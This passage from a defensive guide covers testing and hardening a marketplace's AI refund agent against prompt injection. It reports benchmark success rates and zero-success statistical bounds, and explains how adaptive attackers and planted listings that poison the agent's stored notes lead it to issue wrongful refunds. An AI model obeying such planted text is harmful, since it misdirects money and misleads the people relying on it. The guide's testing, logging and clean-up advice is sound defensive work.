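- **Claude Opus 5 (July):** The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the browser agent succeeded across 129 scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.
- **GPT-5.6 (August):** TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for indirect attacks on the three versions of the model. For the largest version listed, Sol, direct attacks through the chat succeeded only about 0.05% of the time.

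Readers can't use these numbers to rank the companies, because the scenarios, attackers and numbers of attempts all differ. The numbers are more useful for comparing versions of one developer's models on the same test.

### What zero successes can prove

Suppose testers make 300 attempts on the refund agent and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

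*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if each of the 129 browser scenarios counted as one independent trial, the result for Opus 5 would be compatible with an attack success rate of about 2%. A 1% rate may not be negligible for the marketplace. If it received ten hostile messages a day, one would succeed about every ten days.

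Independence is a demanding condition. Thirty attacks that each run ten times make 300 attempts, but if a given attack nearly always works or nearly always fails, the test is worth little more than 30. The bound would then be close to 10%. Published results for Claude Opus 4.5, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* took from another Gray Swan benchmark, show how far real attempts can be from independent:

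| Attempts | Reported success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

This is probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Extrapolating from a single attempt would have exaggerated the risk here.

If the attacker adapts, the error can go the other way. The bound applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test, and an adaptive attacker searches for the messages that get through. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 possible messages would deceive the refund agent. A random sample of 300 would miss all of them 74% of the time, and the testers would report a clean result. An attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 1,000 attempts to find a message that works, and can then use it in every dispute. Testing Spotlighting with more fixed attacks, however many,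 would not have predicted the jump from 1% to above 95%.

A report on an adaptive test should state what the attacker knew about the design, what feedback they received, how many attempts they had, and in what share of scenarios they succeeded. The marketplace could give a few skilled testers a full description of the defences, along with buyer and seller accounts on a copy of the system that uses fake money.

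Engineers can test some defences without having to deceive the model. To test the code that compares a refund with the order record, an engineer can replace the model with a script that requests refunds that are too large, for the wrong order, or submitted twice at the same moment. If the code blocks them all, it will block the same requests from a deceived model, however the attacker worded the message. If any request gets through, the engineer can fix the bug that allowed it.

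### When to test again

Google tests its defences continuously. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes adaptive attacks that run against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Google also looks for new attacks on its Workspace products and catalogues them.

The marketplace can manage with less. It could run its collection of known attacks before every release, since this is cheap and catches old problems that have returned. An adaptive test costs more, so it might take place every few months and after major changes. Each change calls for a different part of the work:

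| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New connector | The inventory for its fields, then attacks through each of them |
| New group of writers in an existing source | Attacks in that group's role |
| New model, or a new setting on the old one | Everything, including ordinary tasks |
| New tool or wider permissions | Attacks from every source that aim to misuse it |
| New instructions, filter or policy | Known attacks, honest twins and ordinary tasks |
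| An incident, or a newly published attack | A version of that attack for each source it could come through |

New writers are easy to miss because a source can add them without any change to the software. If the courier starts letting subcontractors type remarks into its tracking feed, the connector works as before, but the marketplace has to treat those remarks as text from people it has never assessed.

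A new model can resist prompt injection better overall but still be weaker in one respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the document, but notes a greater tendency to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) traces this weakness to text that users paste in themselves, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text among the changes that developers should handle.

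A support worker who pastes a buyer's email into a request would be exposed to this problem. The marketplace's tests would miss it if they only planted text in the mailbox, so they should include a case with pasted text. The application could also give workers a button that attaches the original message as data.

A model's settings also affect how often attacks succeed. In the Gray Swan transfer tests, attacks succeeded 35% of the time against Kimi K2 and 30% when it reasoned before answering. If the model's provider offers a fixed version, the marketplace should use it so that the model doesn't change unnoticed between tests.

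### Logging an action back to its source

When something goes wrong, staff need to know what the agent read before it acted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, recommends recording a run as a graph that links documents, stored notes, tool calls and results. It distinguishes evidence that supports a decision from anything that merely influenced it. A false note can lead an agent to issue a refund without justifying it, so a log of only the sources the agent cites would leave out the influences that investigators most need to see.

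For each case, the refund agent's software should record:

- the support worker's request, and the versions of the model, instructions and policy
- every item that entered the context, with its source, field, writer's account, time and hash
- every proposed tool call, and the item that supplied each value where software can determine this
- the result of each check and approval
- every note the agent saved, with the identifiers of everything in its context at the time.

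The last entry will overstate the connections, as FIDES's labels do, but this is safer than understating them. The software must also write the log itself, because planted text could falsify entries supplied by the agent.

The marketplace needs a copy of what the agent read, not just a link to the original, which may change. This means keeping buyers' private messages for longer, so the marketplace should restrict access to the copies and set a deletion date. It should also store the log where the agent can't change it. If each entry includes a hash of the one before, checking the hashes will reveal changes to old entries, as long as the latest hash is also kept somewhere safe. The survey found that few published systems report protection of this kind.

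### Removing planted content after an incident

Deleting the hostile item is rarely enough. Suppose a seller's listing contains a false rule about damaged goods, and the agent reads it in 12 disputes and saves a note on each. Retrieval later brings those notes into 40 other cases, which produce 40 more notes. Deleting the listing would leave 52 suspect notes, as well as any copies in the search index. The marketplace would need to work through the following steps:

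1. **Stop further harm.** Suspend the refund and email tools, disconnect the source and keep a copy of the evidence. Staff can settle disputes by hand in the meantime.
2. **Trace backwards.** Start with the wrongful refund and examine everything that was in the agent's context, including text it never mentioned.
3. **Look for related items.** Search by the writer's account, the time and similar wording. A search for the exact text would miss a version with one word changed.
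4. **Trace forwards.** Follow the log from each hostile item to every note, summary and index entry made from it, then to anything made from those. Include other agents' memories and cached answers.
5. **Remove and rebuild.** Delete the originals first, or the next synchronisation may bring them back. Then delete everything derived from them and rebuild the index from clean records.
6. **Correct the decisions.** Review all 52 disputes, because some of the honest buyers may be owed money.
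7. **Test before reconnecting.** Run the searches that used to return the planted text, and add the attack to the regular tests.

Some of the deleted notes will have been accurate, and the agent can replace them by writing new ones from the original case records, leaving out the hostile listing. Without a provenance record, the marketplace would have to work out when the listing appeared, restore a copy of the notes from before that date, and discard everything written since.

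There is little evidence on how well such clean-ups work. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests a complete provenance record, and they list how to evaluate recovery as an open problem. The marketplace can at least practise a clean-up on a copy of its system. One engineer plants a harmless, distinctive claim in a listing and lets the agent work for a week, then another tries to find every note that came from the claim.
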